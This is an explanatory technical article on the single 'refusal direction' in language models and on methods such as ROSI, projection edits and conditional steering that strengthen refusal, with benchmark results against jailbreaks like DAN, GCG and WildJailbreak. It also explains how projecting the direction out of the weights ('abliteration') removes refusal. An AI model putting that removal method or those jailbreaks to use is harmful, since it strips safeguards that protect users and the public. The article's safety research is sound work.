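# Adding a single vector to strengthen refusal in language models, and how well it holds up

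## Refusal and the direction that carries it

Chat models with published weights refuse harmful requests largely through a signal along one direction in their internal activations. Adding a vector along that direction makes a model refuse more, and removing the direction makes it refuse less. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reported both effects across thirteen models. Other groups have since used the finding to make models safer with little computation. The best-known version, Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI), writes the vector permanently into a model's weights, using 50 pairs of example prompts and no training run (Abu Shairah, Hammoud et al., 2025, *Turning the Spell Around*). It is less clear how much the added refusal reduces helpfulness, and whether that refusal lasts once somebody else has the weights.

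### What refusal is and how models acquire it

A refusal is a reply that declines a request, typically with a stock opening such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Developers want a model to refuse when a user asks how to build a bomb, but not when a user asks how to bake a cake. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a safe alternative to outright refusal, in which a model is trained to give high-level, non-operational guidance when the content is restricted but not forbidden altogether. Methods that add a refusal vector mostly concern the simpler case, where the model either answers or declines.

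A base model has learned only to continue text. Refusal comes mainly from post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example replies, including refusals of harmful prompts. In preference optimisation, the developer supplies a better and a worse reply to the same prompt, and training raises the odds of the better one. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three versions of each of three base models, one with plain SFT, one with SFT on examples that reason about safety before answering, and one with a preference method called ORPO. They tested each version on 420 harmful prompts, many of them jailbreaks, which are worded to get past a refusal, and on 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful prompts that got a harmful reply, then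 the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Model | Base | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5 / 6.0 | 34.3 / 59.6 | 6.7 / 42.8 | 1.2 / 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.1 / 0.4 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.3 / 17.2 | 7.4 / 62.4 | 4.3 / 24.0 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

Harmful replies fell in all nine cases. Refusals of harmless prompts rose in all nine, by 14 points or more in seven and by less for Gemma and Qwen under reasoning-based training. So ordinary safety training already reduces helpfulness as it increases refusal, and any vector that adds refusal is applied to a model that has lost some helpfulness this way.

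Why should such training leave its mark along a single direction? Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers an explanation from the arithmetic of the first word. Every token in a model's vocabulary has a vector of its own, and the model scores a candidate next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the final activation. Suppose the training example calls for a refusal that begins with token t, whose vector is w_t. The gradient of the loss with respect to the final activation is then

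−w_t + Σ p_k w_k,

where p_k is the probability that the model currently gives to token k. Training moves against the gradient, so the step pushes the activation towards w_t and away from the tokens the model would otherwise have predicted. If nearly all the refusals in the training data open with the same token, nearly all harmful prompts get a push towards the same w_t. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, Labunets found that the activation changes from such steps partly line up with the refusal direction. One small model can't settle the matter, but the account does explain why a behaviour that covers so many topics could end up so concentrated.

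*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) notes that base models decline some harmful instructions, and that one can extract a refusal direction from them. But that direction steers the post-trained version of the same model poorly, because post-training changes the direction. Nguyen and colleagues also found that each training method moved the direction away from the base model's and from those that the other methods produced. Anyone who wants to strengthen refusal therefore has to compute the vector from the model they intend to steer.

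Doing so requires access to the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. When a company serves a model only through its own website or programming interface, users see only text. Anyone can download an open-weight model and then read its activations, train it further or change any of its weights, and the original developer cannot prevent this. Labunets points out that such access lets people modify or remove a model's protections. It also lets a hospital or a software firm add protections before deployment.

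### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, splits text into tokens and keeps a running vector for each one. This vector is the residual stream. Its length is fixed for a given model; in Qwen3-4B, for example, it has 2,560 entries and passes through 36 layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in two steps:

x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

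x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each token separately. Each block ends by multiplying an internal result by a matrix and adding the product to the residual stream. The matrices that "write" to the stream are therefore the attention output matrix W_O, the MLP output matrix W_out, and the embedding matrix, which supplies each token's initial vector.

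Layers only add to the residual stream, so a vector inserted at one layer remains in the sum that later layers receive, unless one of them cancels it. One can insert the vector while the model runs, or change the matrices that write to the stream so that their output includes it.

### Deriving the refusal direction

The usual estimate is a difference in means. It takes two sets of prompts, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The experimenter runs the model on every prompt and records the residual stream at one layer and one token, typically the last token of the prompt, by which point the model has read the whole request. Call the average over the harmful prompts μ and the average over the harmless ones ν. Then

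v = μ − ν and r = v / ‖v‖,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Dividing by the length leaves a vector of length one, the refusal direction r.

Each layer and token gives a different candidate direction, so the experimenter needs a held-out set of prompts to choose among them. Abu Shairah and colleagues keep the candidate that produces the most refusal on harmful validation prompts, provided that it hardly changes the model's output on harmless ones. They measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far one probability distribution departs from another, and allow at most 0.1. The choice of layer matters a good deal. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, intervened at every layer of Qwen3-4B and found the effect concentrated in the middle layers, while interventions in the early layers often reduced the output to repetition.

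An example with three numbers in the stream shows the whole calculation, though real models have thousands. Suppose two harmful prompts give the activations (5, 5, 1) and (3, 7, 3), and two harmless prompts give (2, 1, 3) and (0, 3, 1).

- The means are μ = (4, 6, 2) and ν = (1, 2, 2).
- Their difference is v = (3, 4, 0), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5.
- The refusal direction is r = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

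The dot product of r with an activation measures how far that activation lies along the direction. It is 7.0 and 7.4 for the harmful prompts and 2.0 and 2.4 for the harmless ones. The third entry of the activations varies from prompt to prompt but has the same average in both sets, so r is zero in that entry.

Any other average difference between the two sets also ends up in v. If the harmful prompts are all blunt commands and the harmless ones are mostly polite questions, v will partly reflect politeness. Itai and colleagues tested how much this matters by building matched pairs from templates, such as a tutorial on picking a front-door lock and one on drafting a weekly meal plan. Directions from 64 matched pairs had consistently larger effects than directions from two unrelated collections of prompts. However, the test prompts came from the same templates, which may have favoured the matched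 directions, and the team did not test other kinds of prompt.

### Adding the direction and removing it

Activation addition changes the residual stream while the model runs. With h for the activation at some layer and α for the injection strength, it is

h′ = h + αr.

In the example, steering with α = 5 changes the harmless activation (2, 1, 3) to (5, 5, 3). Its dot product with r rises from 2 to 7, into the range of the harmful prompts. Some papers add multiples of the unnormalised difference v, in which case a coefficient of 1 corresponds to α = ‖v‖. Comparing strengths across papers therefore requires checking which vector each one used.

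Direction removal, which hobbyists call abliteration, deletes whatever lies along r. Applied to a matrix W that writes to the stream, it is

W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W.

Here I is the identity matrix and rrᵀ is the outer product of r with itself, a matrix that projects any vector onto r. After the change, W's output has no component along r, whatever the input. Applying the same projection to the harmful activation (5, 5, 1) subtracts 7r and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 1), whose dot product with r is zero. Weight-based strengthening edits the same matrices as removal, but adds a component along r instead of subtracting one.

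### The 2024 experiments

Steering models by adding vectors was already established in 2023. The idea that refusal in particular runs along one direction dates from 27 April 2024, when Arditi and colleagues posted a preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They released the full paper on 17 June, and it appeared later that year in the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

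"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports experiments on thirteen open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then chose among them using 32 more prompts of each kind. They excluded the last layers, where a direction may only reflect the words the model is about to output. Removing the chosen direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. If only removal had worked, the direction might have been one necessary part among many. Because adding it is enough to trigger refusal of a harmless request, the direction plays a causal role in the decision to refuse.

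In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) later repeated the derivation on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. With the vector added, the three models still answered 0, 3 and 2 percent of 100 harmless prompts, respectively. With the vector subtracted, they failed to refuse between 80 and 85 percent of 100 harmful prompts. Itai and colleagues report that random vectors have no such effect, which rules out the explanation that any large enough disturbance makes a model refuse.

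A model that refuses 97 percent or more of harmless requests, as in the first set of figures, is safe but useless. A defender needs to add enough of the vector to catch the harmful requests that the model now answers, without making it refuse harmless ones. The original experiments also leave open what the direction represents. It could encode "this is harmful", "I should decline", or some mixture, and Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute that a single direction fully explains refusal.

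### The basic measures

Most experiments on strengthening refusal report some version of three percentages.

The harm refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a response judged safe. The judge is usually a guard model, a classifier that labels responses safe or unsafe. Abu Shairah and colleagues measure the rate on 550 harmful instructions in eleven categories, using Meta's Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Arditi and colleagues used its predecessor, Llama Guard 2. Because any response judged safe counts as a refusal, the rate can include garbled replies and vague partial answers.

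The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a response judged harmful under a given attack, such as a role-play that tells the model it has no rules. This rate and the harm refusal rate add up to 100 percent when measured on the same prompts with the same judge. Cheng and colleagues also use the term for harmless prompts, where it means the share that the model answers.

That share is normally called benign compliance. Abu Shairah and colleagues measure it on 512 everyday instructions, and the nine aligned models in their study scored between 98.6 and 100 percent before any edit. Everyday instructions are an easy test, because over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is far more common on prompts that merely sound dangerous, like those behind the second numbers in the table above. A model can therefore do well on everyday instructions and still do badly on those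 prompts.

One more term comes up wherever somebody trains a model after its refusal has been strengthened. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that leaves each original matrix W fixed and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + BA,

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA of rank 8 adjusts 65,536, which puts retraining an open model within reach of people with modest hardware. At rank one, B and A shrink to a single column and a single row, and their product is an outer product of two vectors, the same form of change that ROSI makes without any training.

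## Writing the refusal direction into the weights

Activation addition has to happen every time a model runs, so it needs software that intercepts the residual stream and adds the vector. With a weight edit, the developer computes the refusal direction once, changes the matrices that write to the stream, and saves an ordinary model file that any standard program can load. Arditi and colleagues used such an edit in 2024 to remove refusal. ROSI, which a team at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia published in August 2025, uses one to strengthen it.

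### How ROSI edits a model

Abu Shairah and colleagues call the refusal direction the safety direction and write it as s. They compute it as a difference in means from 50 pairs of prompts and choose among the layers by the rule given earlier, which caps the Kullback–Leibler divergence on harmless prompts at 0.1. They then replace every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

W′ = W + α s wᵀ,

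where w is the average of the rows of W and α is the injection strength.

The matrix W has one row for each entry of the residual stream and one column for each entry of the block's internal result. The vector s is as long as a column of W, and w is as long as a row, so the outer product s wᵀ has the same shape as W. Every column of s wᵀ is a multiple of s, so the product has rank one and the edit can add to the stream only along the refusal direction. The edit uses the same s in every layer, although s comes from just one of them. A model with 36 layers has 73 matrices to edit, two in each layer plus the embedding matrix.

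The edit uses no example replies and no gradients. Once the prompts are in place, the developer has only α left to set.

### What the update does to a layer's output

Abu Shairah and colleagues describe the update as a small, consistent push along s, but a short calculation from the formula shows that the push need not be consistent. They do not report this calculation.

Write x for the vector that enters W, so that the original output is Wx. Each entry of Wx is the dot product of one row of W with x. Averaging the rows and then taking the dot product with x gives the same number as taking all the dot products and then averaging them:

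wᵀx = mean(Wx).

The edited matrix therefore produces

W′x = Wx + α · mean(Wx) · s.

So ROSI adds s to each output, scaled by α times the average entry of that output. When α is positive, this moves the activation towards refusal if the average is positive and away from refusal if it is negative. The formula doesn't ensure that the average is positive, or that it is larger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

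Suppose that the stream has four entries, s = (0, 0, 0, 1) and α = 2.

- The output (0.4, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3) has an average of 0.2. ROSI adds 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 to the last entry, which rises from 0.3 to 0.7.
- The output (−0.5, 0.1, −0.3, 0.3) has an average of −0.1. ROSI adds 2 × (−0.1) = −0.2 to the last entry, which falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

Both outputs started with the same component along the refusal direction, yet the edit strengthened one and weakened the other.

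The average entry depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, which makes it an odd quantity to rely on. Llama-style models rescale the stream by its overall size without first subtracting its average, so reversing the sign of the stream's first entry in every matrix that writes or reads it leaves the model's behavior exactly the same. But the output (0.4, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3) becomes (−0.4, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3), whose average is zero, so ROSI adds nothing to it. The same edit could therefore have different effects on two models that behave identically.

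The pushes from different layers add together because the residual stream is the sum of everything the layers write. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so if the edit covers every matrix that writes to the stream, the total it has added along s at any depth is α times the average entry of everything the unedited matrices would have written up to that point, given the same inputs. Pushes from layers with positive averages partly cancel those from layers with negative averages.

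Since ROSI increases refusal in practice, the net push in the tested models is presumably toward refusal most of the time. The push can be useful even if it is the same for every prompt. In the earlier example with three numbers, the harmful prompts had dot products of about 7 with the refusal direction and the harmless prompts about 2. Suppose the model refuses any prompt above 6, and a jailbreak lowers a harmful prompt to 5. Adding 1.5 to every prompt raises the jailbreak to 6.5, so the model refuses it, and raises the harmless prompts to about 3.5, so the model still answers them. The same push causes over-refusal if a harmless prompt resembles a harmful one closely enough to start at 5.

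### Two other edits along the same direction

ROSI is one of several ways to make a layer write more along s. Two simpler ones are a constant bias and a projection with its sign reversed. With h for the layer's original output Wx, all three edits have the form

h′ = h + (some number) · s,

and they differ in what determines the number.

A constant bias adds the same vector βs to every output. Arditi and colleagues' activation addition does this at one layer and at every token. A matrix cannot add a constant vector, because doubling its input doubles its output, so the layer needs a separate bias term. With positive β, the bias always pushes towards refusal, but it pushes equally hard whether the user asks about a bomb or a cake.

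The sign-reversed projection is

W′ = W + α s sᵀW, which gives h′ = h + α (s · h) s.

This edit multiplies the component that the layer already writes along s by 1 + α. Direction removal is the same formula with α = −1, which sets the component to zero. Algebraically, this edit is the reverse of removal, and ROSI is a different operation, although Abu Shairah and colleagues present it as the opposite of removal.

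The table shows the last entry of each of three outputs after each edit, with s = (0, 0, 0, 1) as before. The strength is β = 0.4 for the bias edit and α = 2 for the other two edits.

| Original output | Constant bias | ROSI | Sign-reversed projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| (−0.5, 0.1, −0.3, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.5, −0.3) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

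The sign-reversed projection depends only on what the layer already writes along s. If the layer writes more along s for harmful prompts, which is likely given how s is derived, the edit adds more along s for those prompts. This makes it somewhat selective, which ROSI's formula is not. Its weakness is that when the layer writes a negative amount along s, as in the bottom row, the edit makes that amount more negative. It also has little to amplify in a model that hardly writes along s.

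The same α has different effects in the two formulas. The average entry of a vector with d entries equals its component along the unit vector in the direction (1, 1, …, 1), divided by √d. For a stream of 2,560 entries, √d is about 51. So if an output had equally large components along that direction and along s, ROSI would need an α about 51 times as large as the sign-reversed projection's to produce the same push.

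Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tested the sign-reversed projection on a version of Llama 2 7B Chat that others had fine-tuned on medical text. They edited the attention and MLP output matrices of a single layer. They then tested the model against GCG, an attack that automatically searches for a string of characters that gets the model to answer when added after a harmful request. GCG's success rate fell from 31 to 4 percent when they used the original chat model's refusal direction, but only to 25 percent when they used the fine-tuned model's own. For another attack, which manipulates how the model picks its words, the success rate fell from 18.4 to 10.8 percent without the usual chat formatting but rose from 1.4 to 2.8 percent with it.

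The GCG result is a little surprising because Arditi and colleagues found that strings of this type suppress the signal along the refusal direction, which should weaken an edit that multiplies that signal. Enough of the signal apparently survived in this model for the edit to work. However, the experiment covered only one fine-tuned model and did not compare the edit with ROSI. When Chhabra and colleagues compared ROSI with their own refined version of the projection, they measured refusals of harmless prompts, which ROSI raised by 5.7 to 9.5 percentage points across five fine-tuned models.

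All three edits add to the residual stream only along s, so anyone who later projects s out of the activations also removes what they added.

### Refusal and jailbreaks in aligned models

Abu Shairah and colleagues applied ROSI to nine aligned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They measured harm refusal rates on the 550 plainly worded instructions described earlier. They measured attack success rates with a different guard model, WildGuard, on several public sets of prompts. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a family of role-play prompts in which the model supposedly has no rules. HarmBench is a standard collection of harmful requests. WildJailbreak contains adversarial prompts modelled on tactics that real users have tried. Each cell gives the percentage before and after the edit.

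| Model | Harm refusal rate | DAN attack success | HarmBench attack success | WildJailbreak attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 98.4 → 99.8 | 5.3 → 1.0 | 6.2 → 3.4 | 42.3 → 8.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.8 → 100.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 3.5 → 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 → 99.1 | 0.3 → 0.0 | 5.9 → 5.3 | 14.8 → 1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5 → 92.7 | 1.3 → 0.0 | 8.4 → 5.6 | 18.7 → 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 36.0 → 7.0 | 31.6 → 12.8 | 91.8 → 58.8 |
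| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.5 → 99.6 | 52.7 → 6.7 | 12.5 → 1.6 | 93.7 → 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8 → 100.0 | 40.3 → 11.7 | 22.5 → 1.9 | 90.7 → 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.9 → 100.0 | 32.3 → 5.0 | 7.2 → 1.6 | 81.2 → 43.9 |
| Yi 6B | 81.3 → 99.5 | 52.0 → 15.3 | 20.9 → 7.8 | 89.4 → 44.6 |

The harm refusal rate rose in all nine models, but only two had much room to improve. Yi 6B gave a harmful reply to about 103 of the 550 instructions before the edit and to about 3 afterwards. For Llama 3.2 1B, the count fell from about 113 to 40. The other seven models already handled at least 90 percent of the instructions safely, and in Qwen2.5 3B the gain was one instruction.

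How well a model refuses plain instructions does not reliably predict how it handles jailbreaks, so the jailbreak results are more informative. Before the edit, Qwen2.5 3B responded safely to 99.5 percent of the plain instructions but harmfully to 93.7 percent of the WildJailbreak prompts. ROSI reduced the harmful response rate on WildJailbreak to 61.5 percent, so most of those attacks still worked. Four other models also started above 80 percent and ended between 37 and 59 percent. The Llama and Gemma models, which started much lower, all ended below 9 percent.

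WildGuardTest, another set of prompts, separates plain harmful requests from adversarial ones, which makes the pattern easier to see. In Qwen2.5 3B, the share of plain requests that got a harmful reply fell by more than four fifths, from 8.3 to 1.2 percent, while the share for adversarial requests fell by less than a third, from 37.4 to 26.7 percent. The adversarial share fell much further in Qwen2.5 7B, from 36.2 to 7.7 percent, so the size of the effect varies widely even within one model family.

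These results make sense if jailbreaks work partly by lowering the signal along the refusal direction. The more a prompt lowers the signal, the larger the push needed to bring it back above the point where the model refuses. A larger α should therefore stop more attacks, but it should also push harmless prompts further towards refusal. At the strengths that Abu Shairah and colleagues chose, compliance with everyday instructions fell by about seven points in the smallest model and by less in the others.

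All of these attacks are fixed sets of prompts that other people wrote before ROSI existed, so they do not measure how the edited models would fare against an attacker who keeps adjusting a prompt until it works. Abu Shairah and colleagues do not offer ROSI as a complete defence against jailbreaks and recommend combining it with guard models and other protections that operate while the model runs.

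### Layers, prompt pairs, languages and borrowed vectors

Editing every layer may be unnecessary. In Yi 6B and Qwen2.5 3B, Abu Shairah and colleagues injected the vector into a block of neighbouring layers centred on the layer it came from, then widened the block step by step. Editing only the central layer improved the harm refusal rate modestly. The rate kept rising until the block covered about 30 to 40 percent of the layers, then levelled off. They conclude that only a limited number of layers contribute to safety. Part of the plateau may have a simpler cause, since a rate already close to 100 percent cannot rise much further.

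They then edited the same numbers of layers but chose the layers at random, with ten draws for each number. On average the results followed a similar curve, but individual draws differed widely. In one draw, editing half the layers of Yi 6B produced a harm refusal rate of 100 percent, slightly above the 99.5 percent from editing all of them. The derivation above suggests that the draws may differ because some layers produce outputs with a positive average and push towards refusal, while others push the opposite way. Anyone with the weights can check this by measuring the average output of each layer.

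The number of prompt pairs seems to matter little. In Qwen2.5 3B, the harm refusal rate was 99.1 percent with a vector from a single pair, 96.5 percent with ten pairs, 99.5 percent with 50 and 98.6 percent with 100. The single-pair result is surprising because the difference between two prompts also includes unrelated features, such as topic and length. A different pair might have given a different result. The unedited model scored 89.8 percent in this test and 99.5 percent in the main comparison, so the two measurements evidently differed in some respect and their gains are not comparable.

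To test whether the vector depends on language, the team translated its prompts into Arabic with another model, Gemma 3 27B, and extracted one vector from the English prompts and one from the Arabic prompts. It then tested each vector in both languages. Each cell gives the harm refusal rate in English, then in Arabic.

| Model | Unedited | ROSI with English vector | ROSI with Arabic vector |
|---|---|---|---|
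| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5 / 71.8 | 92.7 / 86.7 | 92.0 / 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8 / 98.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Yi 6B | 81.3 / 34.6 | 99.5 / 77.8 | 100.0 / 50.9 |

Each vector improved refusal in the other language, so the direction does not merely track particular English or Arabic words. For Arabic prompts, the English vector worked better than the Arabic one in both Yi 6B and Llama 3.2 1B, by 27 points in Yi 6B. But the Arabic vector from Yi 6B produced perfect refusal in English, so the vector itself can't have been bad. Abu Shairah and colleagues suspect that Yi 6B represents safety less consistently across languages. Even after the better of the two edits, the model answered more than a fifth of the harmful Arabic prompts, which a test in English alone would have missed.

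A vector from one model can also be used in another if their residual streams have the same length. The team tested this with Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. The 14B model did better with the larger model's vector than with its own. Its attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 81.2 to 43.9 percent with its own vector and to 34.5 percent with the 32B model's. The 32B model's rate fell from 83.3 to 72.6 percent with its own vector, but only to 76.9 percent with the 14B model's.

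Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that the larger model's vector works well because that model may have learned a clearer representation of safety. But it is not obvious why a vector from another model should work at all, since there is no general reason for the hundredth entry of the stream, for example, to play the same role in two separately trained networks. Either these two models happen to share much of their coordinate system, or ROSI's effect depends less on the exact vector than its name implies. Injecting random vectors with the same formula would help decide between these explanations. Itai and colleagues found that random vectors had no comparable effect, but they added theirs while the model ran and did not use ROSI's formula.

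### Uncensored models

The Dolphin models are open models fine-tuned to ignore safety restrictions. They are a harder case for ROSI because extracting the refusal direction relies on the model treating harmful and harmless prompts differently. If a model is about to answer both, the difference in means mostly reflects topic and wording, and so no longer points towards refusal. In a plot of activations from the Dolphin version of Qwen2.5 3B, the harmful and harmless prompts overlapped heavily.

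The remedy is to put a safety system prompt (instructions that precede the conversation) before every prompt during extraction. It lists categories of harmful request and tells the model to refuse them, always beginning with "I am sorry" or "I can't". With these instructions, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts moved apart. Because the system prompt precedes both groups, the subtraction removes anything it adds equally to both. This leaves the difference between how the model prepares to refuse harmful prompts and how it prepares to answer harmless ones. The developer then edits the weights and removes the system prompt before testing.

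The next table gives harm refusal rates in percent for the four Dolphin models, including the results of extracting the vector without the safety system prompt.

| Dolphin version | Unedited | ROSI, safety prompt during extraction | ROSI, no safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5 | 46.0 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.0 | 86.0 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 | 100.0 | 88.9 |
| Mistral 24B | 64.4 | 92.0 | 47.8 |

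With the safety prompt, the rate rose by 22 to 36 points. Without it, three of the four models had a lower rate than before the edit. So ROSI depends on having a suitable vector, at least in these models. Llama 3.1 8B is the exception, and Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that its uncensoring may not have fully erased the original signal.

The successful edits also show that these models could still refuse when instructed to. The edit makes part of that behaviour permanent. Labunets's account of refusal training raises the possibility that the vector partly reflects the prescribed opening words, since an activation that favours "I am sorry" as the next words should lie partly along the directions of those tokens. A system prompt that called for refusals in varied wording would test this.

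After the edit, the 8B model responded safely to all 550 plain instructions, but DAN prompts, a type of role-play attack, still got harmful answers 82.3 percent of the time, down from 90.3 percent. The model also still answered some plain requests harmfully in other tests. Its rate of harmful replies fell from 20.6 to 14.3 percent on the plain half of WildGuardTest and from 54.7 to 47.2 percent on HarmBench. These tests use different prompts and a different judge, and either could explain part of the difference from the perfect score on the 550 instructions.

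The Dolphin version of Qwen2.5 3B gained more resistance, with attack success falling from 90.3 to 44.0 percent on DAN and from 96.7 to 70.4 percent on WildJailbreak. In the same model, the vector extracted without a safety prompt gave mixed results. The harm refusal rate dropped from 50.0 to 33.6 percent, which alone would suggest that the edit made the model less safe. But DAN attack success also dropped, from 90.3 to 52.7 percent, and harmful replies to plain WildGuardTest requests fell from 28.4 to 18.4 percent. A single safety score is therefore weak evidence about an edit to an uncensored model.

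The choice of vector matters for the sign-reversed projection too. *WRDO* (Evseev, Solodkin and colleagues, October 2026) reported that this edit failed to restore refusal in an uncensored 8B Llama model when it used the plain mean direction, but succeeded with a learned combination of directions. Such a repair can fail when refusal was removed by projecting s out of W, because sᵀW is then zero and the sign-reversed projection along s leaves W unchanged however large α is. ROSI avoids this problem because its update comes from the average row of W, which is generally not zero even after such a removal.

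## Adding the vector while the model runs

With a weight edit such as ROSI, the developer sets the change before anyone types a prompt. Software that adds the refusal direction while the model runs can first measure the activations a prompt produces, then adjust how much of the vector to add, if any. This is called conditional steering, and the methods differ mainly in how they set this amount.

### Layers, tokens and strength

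The basic operation is h′ = h + αr. Research groups differ in the layers, tokens and strength α they choose. Arditi and colleagues steer a single layer. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, compute a separate vector for each layer and add each one at its own layer, across a block such as layers 15 to 20. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, steer every layer at every token.

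Vectors added at several layers accumulate in the residual stream, so a method that steers many layers needs a smaller α at each. For Llama 3.1 8B, Zhao and colleagues typically use multipliers between 0.1 and 0.2 across all layers. For the same model, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, compute the vector in the same way but add it at a single layer, starting from a multiplier of 1.5. No formula gives the right value. Lee and colleagues search for the strength and the layers by hand, since too small an α has no effect and too large an α makes the text incoherent.

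Adding a constant vector also pushes harmless prompts towards refusal, because it raises every prompt's component along r by exactly α. An α large enough to make the model refuse a jailbreak also makes it refuse any harmless prompt whose component starts at the same level or higher. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a constant vector blocked every jailbreak tried on Llama 3.1 8B, but left the model answering only 4 percent of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. To do better, a method needs a measurement other than the component along r to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts.

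### A gate that opens on harmful prompts

Lee and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research, use a second vector for that measurement. Their method, CAST (Conditional Activation Steering), adds the refusal vector v only if the activation passes a test against a condition vector c:

h′ = h + g(h) · αv, where g(h) is either 1 or 0.

The test computes the cosine of the angle between h and its projection onto c. Ignoring a squashing function that Lee and colleagues apply to the projection, this equals |c · h| / (‖c‖ ‖h‖), the share of the activation's length that lies along c in either direction. The gate opens when this number is above or below a threshold, depending on the model. In Hermes 2 Pro, an open 8B model, the software checks the number at layer 7 and opens the gate if it is below 0.048. Once the gate has opened, the software adds the refusal vector at every later step of the reply.

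The two vectors come from different data. For the refusal vector, the team took 100 ordinary instructions and attached 100 typical openings of refusals or of compliant answers, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me". Because the refusing and compliant examples share the same instructions, the vector should contain little about harmful topics. For the condition vector, the team generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction from Alpaca, a public collection. For both vectors, the team used the direction in which the paired activations vary most, rather than a difference in means. An automatic search then picked the layer, threshold and side of the threshold that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

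On 450 harmful prompts that the team had not used for fitting, refusals rose from 45.8 to 90.7 percent in Qwen 1.5 Chat, from 53.1 to 86.2 percent in OLMo SFT and from 19.3 to 83.3 percent in Hermes 2 Pro. Refusals of 500 harmless prompts rose by at most 2.2 percentage points. But those harmless prompts also came from Alpaca, so the test did not show how the gate works on other kinds of harmless text.

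CAST can also enforce rules that have little to do with harm. Lee and colleagues built condition vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning, and combined them with "or" so that the model refuses prompts about either of two subjects. Reversing the test makes the model refuse everything except one subject, which would suit a health assistant. This restriction worked better when the allowed subject differed clearly from the rest. For example, restricting a model to hate speech blocked other prompts more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions.

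### A strength that varies with the prompt

CAST adds either the full vector or nothing. Zhao and colleagues argue that different jailbreaks need different strengths, so their method, AdaSteer, sets the strength from two measurements.

The rejection direction d is the mean activation on harmful prompts that the model refuses, minus the mean on harmful prompts that it answers. Both sets of prompts are harmful, so the subtraction should remove most of the activation related to harm. The harmfulness direction e is the mean on harmless prompts that the model answers, minus the mean on harmful prompts that it answers. The model answers both sets, so the difference should mostly reflect harm, with larger values along e meaning safer prompts.

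For each new prompt, the software computes the position of the activation along d and along e, measured from the average answered harmful prompt. It then applies

h′ = h + α_r d + α_c u,

where α_r is a straight-line function of the position along d, and α_c is one of the position along e. To fit the line for α_r, the team took harmful prompts that the model answered and recorded how much of d each one needed before the model refused. To fit the line for α_c, it took harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused and recorded how much of u each one needed before the model answered. It then adjusted both lines on validation data that included a few jailbreaks.

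The compliance vector u is less independent than the description suggests. Zhao and colleagues define it as the projection of e onto d, that is,

u = (d · e) d.

The vector u is a multiple of d, so the update reduces to h′ = h + [α_r + α_c (d · e)] d. As printed, AdaSteer's formula moves h only along the rejection direction. The harmfulness direction affects how far h moves, and cancels the move for harmless prompts when d · e is negative.

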